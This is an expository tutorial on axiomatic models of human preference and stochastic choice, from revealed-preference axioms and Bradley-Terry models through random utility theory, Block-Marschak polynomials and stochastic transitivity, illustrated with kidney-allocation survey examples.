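# Building models of human preference from axioms of choice

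## Choices, choice probabilities and axioms

A model of human preference is a mathematical description of how people choose, precise enough to predict some of their choices from others. Economists use such models to study demand, psychologists to study judgement, and machine-learning researchers to build systems that act on what people want. Much applied work starts from a formula with a few unknown numbers and fits those numbers to data. The alternative is to start from axioms, which are general statements about how choices are related (for example, that the order in which two options appear makes no difference), and derive a formula once there are enough of them.

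### Options, menus and choices

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked members of the public which of two patients should get the one available kidney. Patient X would gain 25 years of life from the transplant, has two elderly dependents, has waited five years, could work 10 hours a week afterwards and has a normal weight. Patient Y would gain 20 years, has one elderly dependent, has waited seven years, could work 30 hours a week and is overweight.

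Each patient is an *option*, and the set of options on offer is a *menu*. The menu here is {X, Y}, but menus can be larger. A *choice function* c maps each menu M to the set of one or more options a person picks from it. If the person gives X the kidney, c({X, Y}) = {X}, and if they consider the two tied, c({X, Y}) = {X, Y}.

### Choice that never varies

The simplest theory covers a person who always answers the same question in the same way. We write a ≽ b when the person finds a at least as good as b, and a ≻ b when a ≽ b holds but b ≽ a does not. *Completeness* means that for any two options a and b, either a ≽ b or b ≽ a (or both), so the person never finds two patients incomparable. *Transitivity* means that if a ≽ b and b ≽ c, then a ≽ c.

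Transitivity requires more than the absence of cycles of strict preference. Suppose somebody ranks patients by years of life gained but ignores any gap of a year and a half or less. A patient who would gain 21 years then ties with one who would gain 20 and with one who would gain 22, but the 22-year patient beats the 20-year patient. Transitivity fails because 20 is at least as good as 21, and 21 is at least as good as 22, but 20 is not at least as good as 22. In *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes*, Benavoli (2024) takes this kind of threshold, the "just noticeable difference", from the psychologist R. Duncan Luce and treats it as one ordinary reason why people's stated preferences are inconsistent.

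On a finite set of options, completeness and transitivity hold exactly when the preference is a ranking by some *utility* function u, meaning a number u(a) for each option such that a ≽ b if and only if u(a) ≥ u(b). One direction is immediate, because any two numbers are comparable and ≥ is transitive. For the other direction, let u(a) be the number of options that a is at least as good as, counting a itself. If a ≽ b, then by transitivity a is at least as good as everything that b is at least as good as, so u(a) ≥ u(b). If a ≽ b does not hold, completeness gives b ≻ a. Everything in a's count is then in b's count too, and b's count also contains b itself, which a's does not, so u(b) > u(a). (Infinite sets need further, topological conditions.)

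We can observe a person's choices but not ≽ itself. The *weak axiom of revealed preference*, or WARP, is a condition on the choice function alone. In the version that MIT OpenCourseWare (2015) teaches, if menus M and N both contain a and b, and the person picks a from M and b from N, then a must also be among the picks from N. On a finite set, a choice function satisfies WARP if and only if its picks from each menu are the most preferred options under some complete and transitive preference.

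Two choices are enough to test WARP. Suppose a person picks only A from the menu {A, B} and only B from {A, B, C}. This violates WARP, because A was picked when B was available, so A should also be among the picks from the larger menu if B is. No utility function can fit these choices, since the first requires u(A) > u(B) and the second requires u(B) > u(A). Picking only C from the larger menu would be consistent with WARP, because C may be the best of the three.

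Teaching slides from Columbia University split WARP into two conditions. First, an option that the person picks from a large menu must also be a pick in any smaller menu that contains it. Second, if two options tie as picks from a small menu, the person must pick both or neither from any larger menu that contains them. The person in the example violates the first condition. The two conditions together are equivalent to the existence of a utility function, so we can test whether the person maximises utility by testing these conditions, without guessing what the utility function looks like.

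WARP does not rule out cycles in pairwise choices. Someone who picks A over B, B over C and C over A has not violated it, because no two of those menus share more than one option. A violation appears only when the person also chooses from the menu {A, B, C}, where every possible pick contradicts one of the pairwise choices. An analyst with only pairwise data therefore has to check for cycles directly.

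The resulting utility is *ordinal*. If utilities of 3, 2 and 1 fit a person's choices among A, B and C, so do 1,000, 2 and 1, or any other numbers in the same order. Choices that never vary don't show how strongly the person prefers A to B.

### Why probabilities are needed

Patient X got 63.2% of the answers to the kidney question above, which could be because people disagree with one another or because each person wavers. Boerstler and colleagues could distinguish these explanations because they asked the same people the question up to twenty times over two weeks. On average, participants gave their own more frequent answer 85.8% of the time. That average would have been in the mid-sixties if every participant had favoured X with probability 0.632 on each occasion, independently of the last, and 100% if every participant had held a fixed view. So participants both disagreed with one another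 and wavered, with disagreement accounting for more of the variation.

The reasons a single person's choices vary are less clear. Benavoli lists limits on how small a difference a person can discern, random error in how they perceive an option's utility, and conflicting utilities within the same person. Boerstler and colleagues add passing moods and indifference. An indifferent person might alternate between two patients while following a stable rule.

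The natural response is to replace the choice function with a *choice probability*. Here p(a,b) is the probability of choosing a when a and b are on offer, and p(a | M) is the probability of choosing a from a larger menu M. This number can have two meanings, because choices vary both between people and within one person. Chambers and Echenique (2016), in *Stochastic Choice*, begin with the population reading, in which the observer has no data on individuals and sees only how choices are distributed across a group. On the individual reading, p(a,b) is how often one person would choose a if offered the same choice repeatedly.

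A choice probability of p(a,b) = 0.5 can describe very different populations. Perhaps half the people always choose a and the other half always choose b, so anyone asked twice gives the same answer twice. Or perhaps everyone chooses at random each time, with equal probability, so a second answer matches the first only half the time. Population figures may be enough for a hospital's general policy, but a decision aid for one particular doctor needs that doctor's own probabilities. Boerstler and colleagues also warn that pooling answers can dilute minority opinions.

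Axioms about choice probabilities are also harder to test. Two answers can be enough to refute WARP, but no single answer can refute the claim that p(a,b) = 0.7, and even twenty independent answers estimate that probability with a standard error of about 0.1. Every axiom about choice probabilities therefore needs a statistical test, which may mistake noise for a violation or miss a real one.

### Two functional forms

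A *functional form* is a fixed formula for choice probabilities with a limited set of unknowns. The two best-known ones for pairs both give each option a utility and pass the difference through an increasing curve σ, the *link function*, which turns a utility difference into a probability. (Statisticians often keep the name for the inverse of this curve.) In the *Bradley-Terry model* the curve is the logistic one:

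p(a,b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u(a) − u(b)))

In the *probit model* it is Φ, the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution:

p(a,b) = Φ(u(a) − u(b))

Equal utilities give a probability of one half under both Bradley-Terry and probit. A utility difference of 1 gives 0.73 under Bradley-Terry and 0.84 under probit. Utility is no longer only ordinal, since changing utilities of 3, 2 and 1 to 1,000, 2 and 1 keeps the ranking but turns a mild preference for A over B into a near certainty. Each curve can be derived by adding random noise to the utilities, with Gumbel noise giving the logistic curve and Gaussian noise giving the normal.

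The difference between the individual and population readings matters for these formulas too, because a formula can hold for every individual in a group but fail for the group's average probabilities. Suppose half of a group follow Bradley-Terry with p(a,b) = p(b,c) = 0.9, and therefore p(a,c) = 0.99, while the other half have probability 0.5 for every pair. Both halves fit the formula exactly. The group averages are 0.7, 0.7 and 0.74, but a Bradley-Terry model with 0.7 for the first two pairs gives 0.84 for the third.

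### Axioms first, domain assumptions second

To apply Bradley-Terry to patients, Boerstler and colleagues wrote the log-odds of choosing one patient over another as a weighted sum of the differences between them, such as number of dependents and extra years of life. This is a standard approach, and it involves at least four assumptions: (1) the order of presentation does not matter; (2) among any three patients, the choice probabilities for two pairs determine the probability for the third, specifically through the logistic curve; (3) features add up without affecting one another; and (4) each extra unit of a feature counts as much as the one before. If the model predicts badly, we cannot tell from the poor fit alone which assumption is false.

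For some people, the last claim is probably the one that fails. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2025) points to participants in an interview study who cared whether a patient had any dependents but not how many. A linear weight on the number of dependents misdescribes these people, though the other three claims may still hold for them.

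Their remedy is to separate the assumptions and add them in stages. An *axiom* is a condition on choices that mentions no formula and is meant to be reasonable for choices in general, whereas a *domain assumption* is reasonable only for a particular kind of choice. For example, few people would dispute that more years of life gained never counts against a kidney patient, but it would be unreasonable to assume that a warmer room is never worse. In Benavoli's example of home heating, Alice has three favourite temperatures, one each for exercise, work and relaxing. Her utility rises and falls between them, which breaks no axiom. Cousins and colleagues therefore hold that the failure of a domain assumption should rarely be surprising, and they add such assumptions only after the axioms have determined the model's general form.

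The attraction is that each assumption can face its own test, and that when a test goes badly the analyst knows what to drop. Take *complementarity*, the condition that p(a,b) = 1 − p(b,a), where the first-named option is the one on the left of the screen. Suppose A gets the kidney 75% of the time from the left-hand side and 65% of the time from the right. Then p(A,B) = 0.75 and p(B,A) = 0.35. These sum to 1.10 rather than 1, so complementarity fails, and nobody had to estimate a utility to find that out. (Random swapping of sides, which is what Boerstler and colleagues did, averages such a bias away, here to 0.70, without measuring it.)

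Some axioms in the literature, however, are technical, and no finite experiment can check them. For example, Cousins and colleagues assume that for any option and any probability strictly between 0 and 1, there is a second option that the first beats with exactly that probability. No finite list of patients could satisfy this. Researchers can also interpret a violation in two ways, and the data cannot settle which is right. Cousins and colleagues intend their axioms partly as a description of how people would like to decide, free of slips and pressures. On that view, a person who favours the left-hand patient has perhaps made a mistake, and a model that keeps complementarity reflects their better judgement. Someone who only wants to predict the next answer would take the same data as a reason to drop the axiom.

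### Three patients and one missing number

A small example will show how much each axiom adds. There are three patients, A, B and C, with p(A,B) = 0.7 and p(B,C) = 0.8, and p(A,C) is unknown.

Complementarity alone allows p(A,C) to be anything from 0 to 1. The axiom gives p(B,A) = 0.3 and p(C,B) = 0.2 but implies nothing more about these data, because it only relates the two orders of a single pair. Guessing that p(A,C) is high, as most people would, already assumes some form of transitivity, which some sensible-looking ways of choosing can violate. One is tallying, which means counting the features that favour each patient and choosing the patient with more. According to Cousins and colleagues, some people use this rule of thumb for kidney decisions.

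| Patient | Years of life gained | Dependents | Years waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25 | 0 | 5 |
| B | 20 | 2 | 3 |
| C | 10 | 1 | 7 |

A beats B on years gained and years waiting, B beats C on years gained and dependents, and C beats A on dependents and years waiting. Consider a person who picks the option that wins on more criteria, but whose lapses of attention lower the probability of choosing A over B to 0.7 and B over C to 0.8. This person would satisfy complementarity and still choose C over A more often than not.

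Cousins and colleagues prove that under complementarity alone, on any finite or countable set of options, one can always write p(a,b) = h(s(a) − s(b)) for some score s and some function h, so writing the model in terms of a difference between scores adds no restriction by itself. Powers of two work as scores because each pair of distinct options then has its own difference. If s(A) = 1, s(B) = 2 and s(C) = 4, the differences for the pairs (A,B), (B,C) and (A,C) are −1, −2 and −3, so h can be 0.7 at −1, 0.8 at −2 and any probability at −3, say 0.1. These scores only label pairs and measure nothing. Bradley-Terry and probit restrict the choice probabilities further because σ is increasing, which complementarity gives no reason to expect.

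Without further axioms, each pair of options is a separate problem, so n options give n(n − 1)/2 probabilities to learn. That is 3 for three patients, 45 for ten and 4,950 for a hundred. Some machine-learning methods take roughly this approach, learning a preference directly as a function of two options, without a utility function. If people's choices are transitive, such a method has to learn this from the data, and Benavoli notes that doing so takes a great deal of data.

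## Random utility as a distribution over rankings

Under tallying, a person can choose A over B, B over C and C over A, a pattern that no ranking of the three patients could produce. The *random utility model* rules out this pattern while still letting choices vary. In this model, every choice comes from some complete and transitive ranking, and only the ranking changes from one choice to the next. Turansick (2021), in *Identification in the Random Utility Model*, credits the model to Block and Marschak's *Random Orderings and Stochastic Theories of Response* (1959).

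A random utility model can be written as a probability distribution μ over all strict rankings of a finite set of options. Someone who faces a menu M draws a ranking from μ and picks the option in M that it places highest. The probability of choosing a from M, written p(a | M), is therefore the total probability under μ of the rankings that place a above everything else in M. The distribution can describe a population, where each person has a fixed ranking and μ gives the share of people with each one, or an individual whose ranking shifts with mood or attention.

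Despite its name, the model needs no utility numbers. It can also be defined by drawing a utility function at random instead of a ranking. *Lecture Note on the Theory of Random Utility Models* (Saito, 2019) shows that the two definitions produce the same choice probabilities on a finite set, since a utility function without ties is a ranking with numbers attached. Ties must have probability zero because Saito's definition counts a tie towards both options, so the choice probabilities would otherwise sum to more than 1.

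Bradley-Terry and probit are random utility models in which μ comes from independent noise around a fixed utility for each option. Here μ can be any distribution over rankings, so it has 5 free parameters for three options and 3,628,799 for ten. The model still restricts choice probabilities, because the same μ must apply to every menu. If μ could change with the menu, any choice probabilities would fit. A set of conditions on the choice probabilities determines whether a single μ could produce them.

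### Adding an option to the menu

Suppose a menu M grows into a larger menu N. A ranking that places a above everything else in N also places it above everything else in M, so

p(a | M) ≥ p(a | N).

Under this condition, called *regularity*, adding an option to a menu cannot raise the probability of choosing one that was already there. It is the probabilistic counterpart of one half of WARP, the condition that an option chosen from a large menu must also be chosen from any subset of that menu that contains it. Choices in experiments with decoy options have violated regularity, though it sounds hard to object to.

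With three options, the model implies only regularity. With four, choices can satisfy regularity and still contradict the model. Suppose a gets 50% of choices against b alone, 30% when c is added, 30% when d is added instead, and 5% when both are added. These shares satisfy regularity. But c and d each lower a's share by 20 points when added alone, so under the model adding both can lower it by at most 40 points (less if some of the rankings that put a above b put both c and d above a). Option a should therefore keep at least 10%, but it gets only 5%.

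### The Block-Marschak polynomials

Block and Marschak defined a quantity that covers all such cases at once. For an option a in a menu M, the *Block-Marschak polynomial* is

q(a, M) = Σ (−1)^(|N| − |M|) p(a | N),

where the sum runs over every menu N that contains M, including M itself. We start from a's probability in M, subtract its probability in each menu with one more option, add back its probability in each menu with two more, and so on. In the four-option example, q(a, {a,b}) = 0.50 − 0.30 − 0.30 + 0.05 = −0.05.

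If the data come from a distribution over rankings, q(a, M) is the probability of drawing a ranking in which a beats everything else in M and loses to everything outside M. In any ranking where a is the best option in M, a and the options it beats form a menu N that contains M. Each such ranking has exactly one N, so p(a | M) is the sum of q(a, N) over all menus N that contain M. Solving these equations for q gives the alternating sum above.

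Block and Marschak proved that random utility requires every polynomial q to be at least zero, because a probability cannot be negative. In 1978 the mathematical psychologist Jean-Claude Falmagne proved the converse. If choice probabilities are known for every menu and no q is negative, some distribution over rankings produces those probabilities.

For three options we can write everything out. Keep p(A,B) = 0.7 and p(B,C) = 0.8 from the running example, and suppose for the moment that p(A,C) = 0.85 and that the three-way menu splits 65%, 25% and 10% between A, B and C. The polynomials for A are:

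- q(A, {A,B,C}) = 0.65, the probability that A comes first
- q(A, {A,B}) = 0.70 − 0.65 = 0.05, the probability of the ranking C, A, B
- q(A, {A,C}) = 0.85 − 0.65 = 0.20, the probability of the ranking B, A, C
- q(A, {A}) = 1 − 0.70 − 0.85 + 0.65 = 0.10, the probability that A comes last

The polynomials for two-option menus each single out one ranking, so together they give the whole distribution.

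| Ranking, best first | Probability in the pair | Probability in the three-way menu | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | B over C: 0.80 | B: 0.25 | 0.55 |
| A, C, B | C over B: 0.20 | C: 0.10 | 0.10 |
| B, A, C | A over C: 0.85 | A: 0.65 | 0.20 |
| B, C, A | C over A: 0.15 | C: 0.10 | 0.05 |
| C, A, B | A over B: 0.70 | A: 0.65 | 0.05 |
| C, B, A | B over A: 0.30 | B: 0.25 | 0.05 |

Requiring each difference to be nonnegative is regularity applied to one option and one pair, so regularity suffices here. The polynomials for single options add no further conditions, since the probability that a comes last is the sum of two rows. If p(a | {a,b}) = 0.50 and p(a | {a,b,c}) = 0.55, regularity fails, because q(a, {a,b}) = −0.05 and the ranking c, a, b would need a probability of −5%.

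For larger sets, Turansick makes Falmagne's half of the theorem fairly intuitive with a picture from a 2004 proof by Fiorini. A ranking is treated as an order for removing options from the full set, best first. The ranking a, b, c leads from {a,b,c} to {b,c}, then to {c}, then to the empty set. The polynomial q(a, M) is the amount of probability that passes from M to M without a. The definition of q ensures that as much probability enters each intermediate set as leaves it, whatever the data. So if no amount is negative, the polynomials describe a flow from the full set to the empty set, and any such flow can be split into paths. Each path is a ranking, and the amount that flows along it is that ranking's probability.

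### An axiom for any collection of menus

The polynomials require data from every menu, and ten options form 1,013 menus of at least two options. Daniel McFadden and Marcel Richter's *axiom of revealed stochastic preference* can be applied to whichever menus the analyst has data on. A *trial* is a menu together with some subset of it, and a ranking passes the trial if the menu's highest-ranked option lies in the subset. The axiom is that, for any finite list of trials, repeats allowed, the probabilities of choosing from the subsets add up to no more than the largest number of trials that any one ranking passes.

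In the earlier failing case, the trials "a from {a,b,c}" and "b from {a,b}" have probabilities 0.55 and 0.50. No ranking can produce both choices, because a ranking with a on top cannot have b above a. Under random utility, the two probabilities can therefore add up to at most 1, but here they add up to 1.05.

Random utility implies the axiom because the sum of the choice probabilities is the expected number of trials that a randomly drawn ranking passes, which cannot exceed the maximum number that any one ranking passes. The converse is harder to prove. Earlier proofs either ran to several pages or relied on several intermediate results, but *Revealed Stochastic Preference* (Stoye, 2019) proves the whole equivalence in one short, elementary paragraph.

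Stoye treats the data as a point in space whose coordinates are the choice probabilities. These form a list Π, with an entry for each option in each menu. Each ranking gives a list R of the same length, with a 1 for the highest-ranked option in each menu and a 0 everywhere else. Random utility data are weighted averages of these lists, so the model is the set of all such averages. This set is the *convex hull* of the lists R, a solid with flat faces and a deterministic ranking at each corner.

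The axiom depends only on how many times a list of trials counts each entry, so we can replace the list with those counts, a list T of non-negative whole numbers. Write T·Π for the sum of the entries of Π weighted by T. The axiom becomes T·Π ≤ max T·R for every such T, where the maximum is over rankings. The proof widens the range of T until the inequality describes the solid exactly.

1. It holds for non-negative fractions too, because multiplying both sides by a positive number changes nothing.
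2. It holds for all non-negative real numbers, because fractions approximate them as closely as we like and a "≤" survives taking limits.
3. It holds even when T has negative entries. Add a constant k to every entry, large enough to remove the negative ones. The entries for each menu sum to 1 in Π and in every R, so both sides rise by k times the number of menus and the comparison is unaffected.
4. If Π were outside the solid, a flat plane would separate the two, which means that some T would make T·Π larger than every T·R. Step 3 rules this out, so Π is inside the solid, and some distribution over rankings produces the data.

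Each step also works in reverse. Stoye points out that the same argument covers any list of permitted deterministic behaviours, mixed in any proportions, and not just rankings.

### Pairwise data and the triangle condition

Surveys like the kidney study offer only pairs, so there is no three-way menu against which to check regularity. The axiom still applies. Take the trials "a from {a,b}", "b from {b,c}" and "c from {c,a}". A ranking can pass at most two of them, since passing all three would make it a cycle. This gives the *triangle condition*:

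p(a,b) + p(b,c) + p(c,a) ≤ 2

In the running example, 0.7 + 0.8 + p(C,A) ≤ 2, so p(C,A) is at most 0.5. The inattentive tallier chooses C over A more than half the time, so no distribution over rankings can produce the tallier's choices.

The model implies no tighter bound. If the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, then p(A,B) = 0.7, p(B,C) = 0.8 and p(A,C) = 0.5. If ABC, BAC and ACB have those same probabilities instead, p(A,B) and p(B,C) are unchanged, but p(A,C) = 1. Mixtures of the two distributions produce every value of p(A,C) in between. So for these values of p(A,B) and p(B,C), random utility restricts p(A,C) to the range from 0.5 to 1.

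The condition is weaker still when preferences are mild. If p(a,b) and p(b,c) are both 0.6, then p(a,c) can be as low as 0.2, so majority preferences can form a cycle even though every individual ranking is transitive.

For pairwise data on up to five options, random utility implies only the triangle conditions, one for each direction around each triple. Stoye attributes this result to a 1980 paper by Dridi. It fails with six options, x₁, x₂, x₃, y₁, y₂ and y₃. Suppose that each y always beats the two x's with a different number, so that y₁ always beats x₂ and x₃, and that in every other pair each option wins half the time. Every triple satisfies the triangle conditions. However, y₁ is always above x₂ and y₂ is always above x₁, so a ranking with x₁ above y₁ and x₂ above y₂ would contain a cycle. The same holds for the other numbers. At most one x can therefore beat the y with its own number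 in any ranking, so p(x₁,y₁), p(x₂,y₂) and p(x₃,y₃) can sum to at most 1, but here they sum to 1.5.

### Testing by linear programming

An analyst who cannot list all the inequalities can look for the distribution directly. Kitamura and Stoye developed this approach for consumer demand, and *A dual approach to nonparametric characterization for random utility models* (Koida and Shirai, 2024) describes it compactly. The analyst builds a matrix with one column for each deterministic pattern of choices that a rational person could show, then checks whether some set of non-negative weights on the columns reproduces the data. Standard linear programming software solves small cases immediately. If suitable weights exist, they are a distribution over rankings. If none exist, the solver can return a list of trials that violates the axiom, which shows where the model fails.

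Observed frequencies contain sampling error, so they may fall slightly outside the solid even when the model is true. Kitamura and Stoye's statistical test therefore uses the distance between the frequencies and the nearest point the model allows.

The difficulty is the number of columns. Five options have 120 rankings, ten have about 3.6 million and twenty have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸. An alternative is to work out the faces of the solid, which give a complete list of inequalities, and check those instead. With data from every menu, the Block-Marschak polynomials provide this list, and for ten options there are only 5,120 of them. With pairs alone there are just 45 probabilities to check, but nobody has a usable list of conditions for them. Stoye calls the general conversion from corners to faces computationally prohibitive. *Axiomatization of Random Utility Model with Unobservable Alternatives*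 (Kono, Saito and Sandroni, 2023) reports that finding a complete list without redundant inequalities has been an open problem for pairwise data since the 1980s. The abstract of a talk, *Random ordering models and flow polytopes*, describes an efficient characterisation as infeasible unless P = NP, that is, unless a large family of apparently intractable problems has fast solutions. Pairwise data are harder to test than the fuller data because the simple form of the polynomials depends on the missing menus.

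When the choice problem has special structure, it can be possible to list the inequalities explicitly. Koida and Shirai do this for shoppers who face different prices and budgets. When data fail their test, the result shows which groups of budgets must involve cyclical choices and what share of the population, at most, could still be rational.

### Different populations, same choices

Even perfect data from every menu may not reveal the distribution over rankings. Turansick discusses an example by the economist Peter Fishburn with four options. In one population, half the people rank them abcd and half badc, while in another, half rank them abdc and half bacd. The two populations choose each option equally often from every menu, even though they have no ranking in common.

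All four rankings place a and b above c and d. So in both populations, a and b are each chosen half the time from any menu that contains both, and if a menu has only one of them, that one is always chosen. From {c,d}, each is chosen half the time. The two populations therefore have the same choice probabilities. They differ in how preferences are correlated, since people who prefer a to b also prefer c to d in the first population but prefer d to c in the second. If each person keeps a single ranking, asking the same people to choose from both {a,b} and {c,d} would tell the populations apart. If each person draws a fresh ranking for every choice, no number of choices would tell them apart.

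Choice probabilities cannot always determine a unique distribution over rankings. With four options, the distribution has 23 free parameters, but all the menus together give only 17 independent choice probabilities. With three options, both counts are 5, and the distribution is always unique.

In the flow picture, all the probability in Fishburn's example reaches the set {c,d}, half with a removed first and half with b removed first. Half then leaves by removing c and half by removing d. The data fix these four amounts but not how the two incoming streams divide between the two outgoing ones. Turansick proves that non-uniqueness always takes this form, with two streams that meet, perhaps run together for a while, and separate again. One consequence is that with four or more options, a distribution that gives every ranking some probability is never unique. Another is that if data from every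 menu do not determine the distribution, they do not determine which rankings have positive probability either.

Economists can restore uniqueness by restricting the rankings. Apesteguia, Ballester and Lu, for example, assume that the rankings in a population can be lined up so that each pair of options switches places at most once along the line. But Chambers and Turansick (2024) prove that as the number of options grows, the fraction of all rankings that an identified model can allow falls rapidly to zero.

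Passing the test also doesn't show that anyone in the population has a ranking. In *Irrational Random Utility Models*, Caliari and Petri (2024) imagine diners who choose among chicken, steak and frogs' legs. Half rank chicken first and steak second, half do the reverse, and everybody puts frogs' legs last. In a second population, half choose chicken over steak but switch to steak when frogs' legs are on the menu, and the other half do the opposite. Everyone in the second population violates WARP, yet the restaurant's sales from every menu are the same. The sales match only because the two halves' switches cancel out. If the original population had split 51 to 49, at least 2% of any population with the same sales would have to be rational. But Caliari and Petri also show that almost all random utility data, including any in which every option on a menu is sometimes chosen, are compatible with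 some fraction of irrational people. This matters most for welfare judgements, because a planner who infers rankings from aggregate choices may be attributing preferences to people who don't have them.

### Unobserved options and framing

Kono and colleagues recently extended the theory to data in which some choices are unobserved. In their example, ticket revenue shows how many people in a city take the bus or the train, but nobody records who walks and who drives. The analyst can compute only some of the Block-Marschak polynomials, and these must satisfy a second condition besides being non-negative. For certain groups of sets in the flow picture, the probability that flows in must be at least as large as the part of the outflow that the analyst can see. A polynomial that is too large can therefore refute the model, just as a negative one can. Applied researchers often merge walking and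 driving into a single "outside option", which discards this second condition. Kono and colleagues also give an algorithm for bounding the missing shares, similar to the bound on p(A,C).

Cheung and Masatlioglu (2025), in *Frame-Dependent Random Utility*, keep the menu fixed and vary which products a shop highlights. They assume that highlighting a product never lowers its utility and leaves the utility of other products unchanged. In their example, product a sells to 70% of customers when the shop highlights nothing, to 45% when it highlights either b or c, and to 10% when it highlights both. The model can't produce these shares, even though they look like an ordinary response to advertising, and the reason is the same arithmetic as in the four-option example. Highlighting b or c alone draws away 25 points, so highlighting both can draw away at most 50, and a should keep at least 20% of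 customers. The usual polynomials cover only the highlighted products, so Cheung and Masatlioglu add conditions for the rest.

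## Weak, moderate and strong stochastic transitivity

Under random utility every ranking is transitive, yet majority preferences can still form a cycle. *Stochastic transitivity* applies to the choice probabilities themselves and comes in three strengths. Each version covers any three options with p(a,b) ≥ 1/2 and p(b,c) ≥ 1/2, and each sets a lower bound on p(a,c):

- *weak*: p(a,c) ≥ 1/2
- *moderate*: p(a,c) ≥ min{p(a,b), p(b,c)}
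- *strong*: p(a,c) ≥ max{p(a,b), p(b,c)}

Strong stochastic transitivity implies moderate, which implies weak. In the running example, where p(A,B) = 0.7 and p(B,C) = 0.8, p(A,C) must be at least 0.5 under the weak condition, 0.7 under the moderate one and 0.8 under the strong one. The inattentive tallier chooses C over A more often than not, and so violates all three.

*Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon) uses slightly stricter definitions. Under its moderate condition, p(a,c) can equal the smaller of the other two probabilities only if all three are equal, so p(A,C) must be above 0.7. Its strong condition likewise requires p(A,C) to be above 0.8. No finite set of choices could distinguish the two versions, but the theorems below need the stricter ones.

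### Comparison with random utility

Weak transitivity and random utility do not imply each other. *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) gives an example of random utility without weak transitivity. A professor teaches on Mondays, Wednesdays and Fridays, in a different building each day, and always meets her student at whichever of two proposed places is nearer. From nearest to farthest, the order of the places a, b and c is abc from the first building, bca from the second and cab from the third. Over many weeks she therefore chooses a over b two thirds of the time, b over c two thirds of the time, and c over a two thirds of the time. Each choice follows a transitive ranking, but the probabilities violate even weak transitivity. The same arithmetic produces Condorcet's paradox, where three voters with these rankings create a majority cycle.

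Weak transitivity does not imply the triangle condition either. Suppose p(a,b) = p(b,c) = 0.9 and p(a,c) = 0.5. Weak transitivity holds, but the probabilities around the cycle sum to 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.5 = 2.3, above the triangle condition's limit of 2. At most 10% of rankings can put b above a and at most 10% can put c above b, so at least 80% must put a above c, but p(a,c) is only 0.5. In the running example, the two lower bounds on p(a,c) happen to coincide, because 0.7 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.5.

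Moderate transitivity is closer to random utility. It always implies the triangle condition, because the smaller of p(a,b) and p(b,c) is never less than p(a,b) + p(b,c) − 1. With up to five options, the triangle conditions are sufficient for random utility, so any moderately transitive pairwise data fit some distribution over rankings. This is not true with six options, for which He and Natenzon give a counterexample. It has the same structure as the six-option case in the previous section, but the even splits are made slightly uneven so that the probabilities are moderately transitive.

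### One utility number per option

Under weak transitivity, the majority preference on a finite set is complete and transitive, so some utility u satisfies p(a,b) ≥ 1/2 exactly when u(a) ≥ u(b). But u only predicts which option the person will choose more often, and weak transitivity hardly limits how much more often. If the person chooses a over b 95% of the time and b over c 95% of the time, they may choose a over c only 51% of the time.

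The strong condition makes u far more informative. He and Natenzon credit Tversky and Russo (1969) with proving that it is equivalent to *simple scalability*, provided no choice is certain. A model is simply scalable if

p(a,b) = F(u(a), u(b))

for some function F that strictly increases in u(a) and strictly decreases in u(b). Everything about an option that affects its chances against any other is then in a single number. To see why strong transitivity follows, suppose that u(a) ≥ u(b) ≥ u(c). Option a does at least as well against c as b does, so p(a,c) ≥ p(b,c). And a does at least as well against c as against b, because c is the weaker opponent, so p(a,c) ≥ p(a,b).

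Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons*, express strong transitivity as a pattern in a table of choice probabilities, which also turns out to help with estimation. With the options in order from best to worst, entries never fall along a row and never rise down a column. If p(A,C) = 0.85, the three patients fit the pattern:

| Probability of choosing | against A | against B | against C |
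|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

If p(A,C) were 0.75, the last column would be 0.75, 0.80, 0.50. Patient B would then be chosen over C more often than A is, even though most choices favour A over B, and assigning each patient a single number could not explain that. All utility-difference models, including Bradley-Terry and probit, are simply scalable, but some simply scalable probabilities do not fit any utility-difference model.

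### Similar options

An old objection to the strong condition, which He and Natenzon trace to Georgescu-Roegen (1958), also circulates in a version by the statistician L. J. Savage. A child can't decide between a bicycle and a pony and would choose either half the time. The child is then offered a second bicycle, identical to the first except that it has a bell. The child always prefers the bicycle with the bell to the one without, but still can't decide between it and the pony. Strong transitivity would require the child to choose the bicycle with the bell over the pony every time, even though the bell is only a small improvement. Moderate transitivity requires only that the child choose it more than half the time.

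A single utility per option fails here because the difficulty of a choice depends on the pair. The two bicycles are easy to compare since they differ in one respect, while a bicycle and a pony differ in almost every respect. The *moderate utility model*, which Halff proposed in 1976, adds a distance d(a,b) between options and divides the utility difference by it:

p(a,b) = F( (u(a) − u(b)) / d(a,b) )

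Here F is strictly increasing and F(x) = 1 − F(−x). The distance d must be symmetric, be positive for any two different options, and satisfy the triangle inequality d(a,c) ≤ d(a,b) + d(b,c). For a given utility difference, a larger distance brings the choice probability closer to one half.

Suppose the plain bicycle and the pony have utility 0 and the bicycle with the bell has utility 1. Let the bicycles be 0.5 apart and each be 5 away from the pony, and let F be the standard normal distribution function Φ. The child then chooses the bicycle with the bell over the plain one with probability Φ(2), or about 0.98, but over the pony with probability Φ(0.2), or about 0.58. Probit with correlated noise is a model of this kind, in which the distance is the standard deviation of the difference between two noisy utilities. If the child's feelings about the two bicycles rise and fall together, the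 difference between their utilities varies much less than the difference between a bicycle's utility and the pony's.

He and Natenzon prove that, on a finite set, choice probabilities fit a moderate utility model if and only if they are moderately transitive. The proof that the model implies moderate transitivity is short. The *strength of preference* between two options is the ratio of their utility difference to their distance. If u(a) ≥ u(b) ≥ u(c), the utility difference between a and c is the sum of the differences from a to b and from b to c, and the distance between a and c is at most the sum of the corresponding distances. The strength of preference for a over c is therefore at least the average of the strengths for a over b and b over c, weighted by distance. An average can't be below the smaller of its two values, so p(a,c) can't be below the smaller of p(a,b) and p(b,c).

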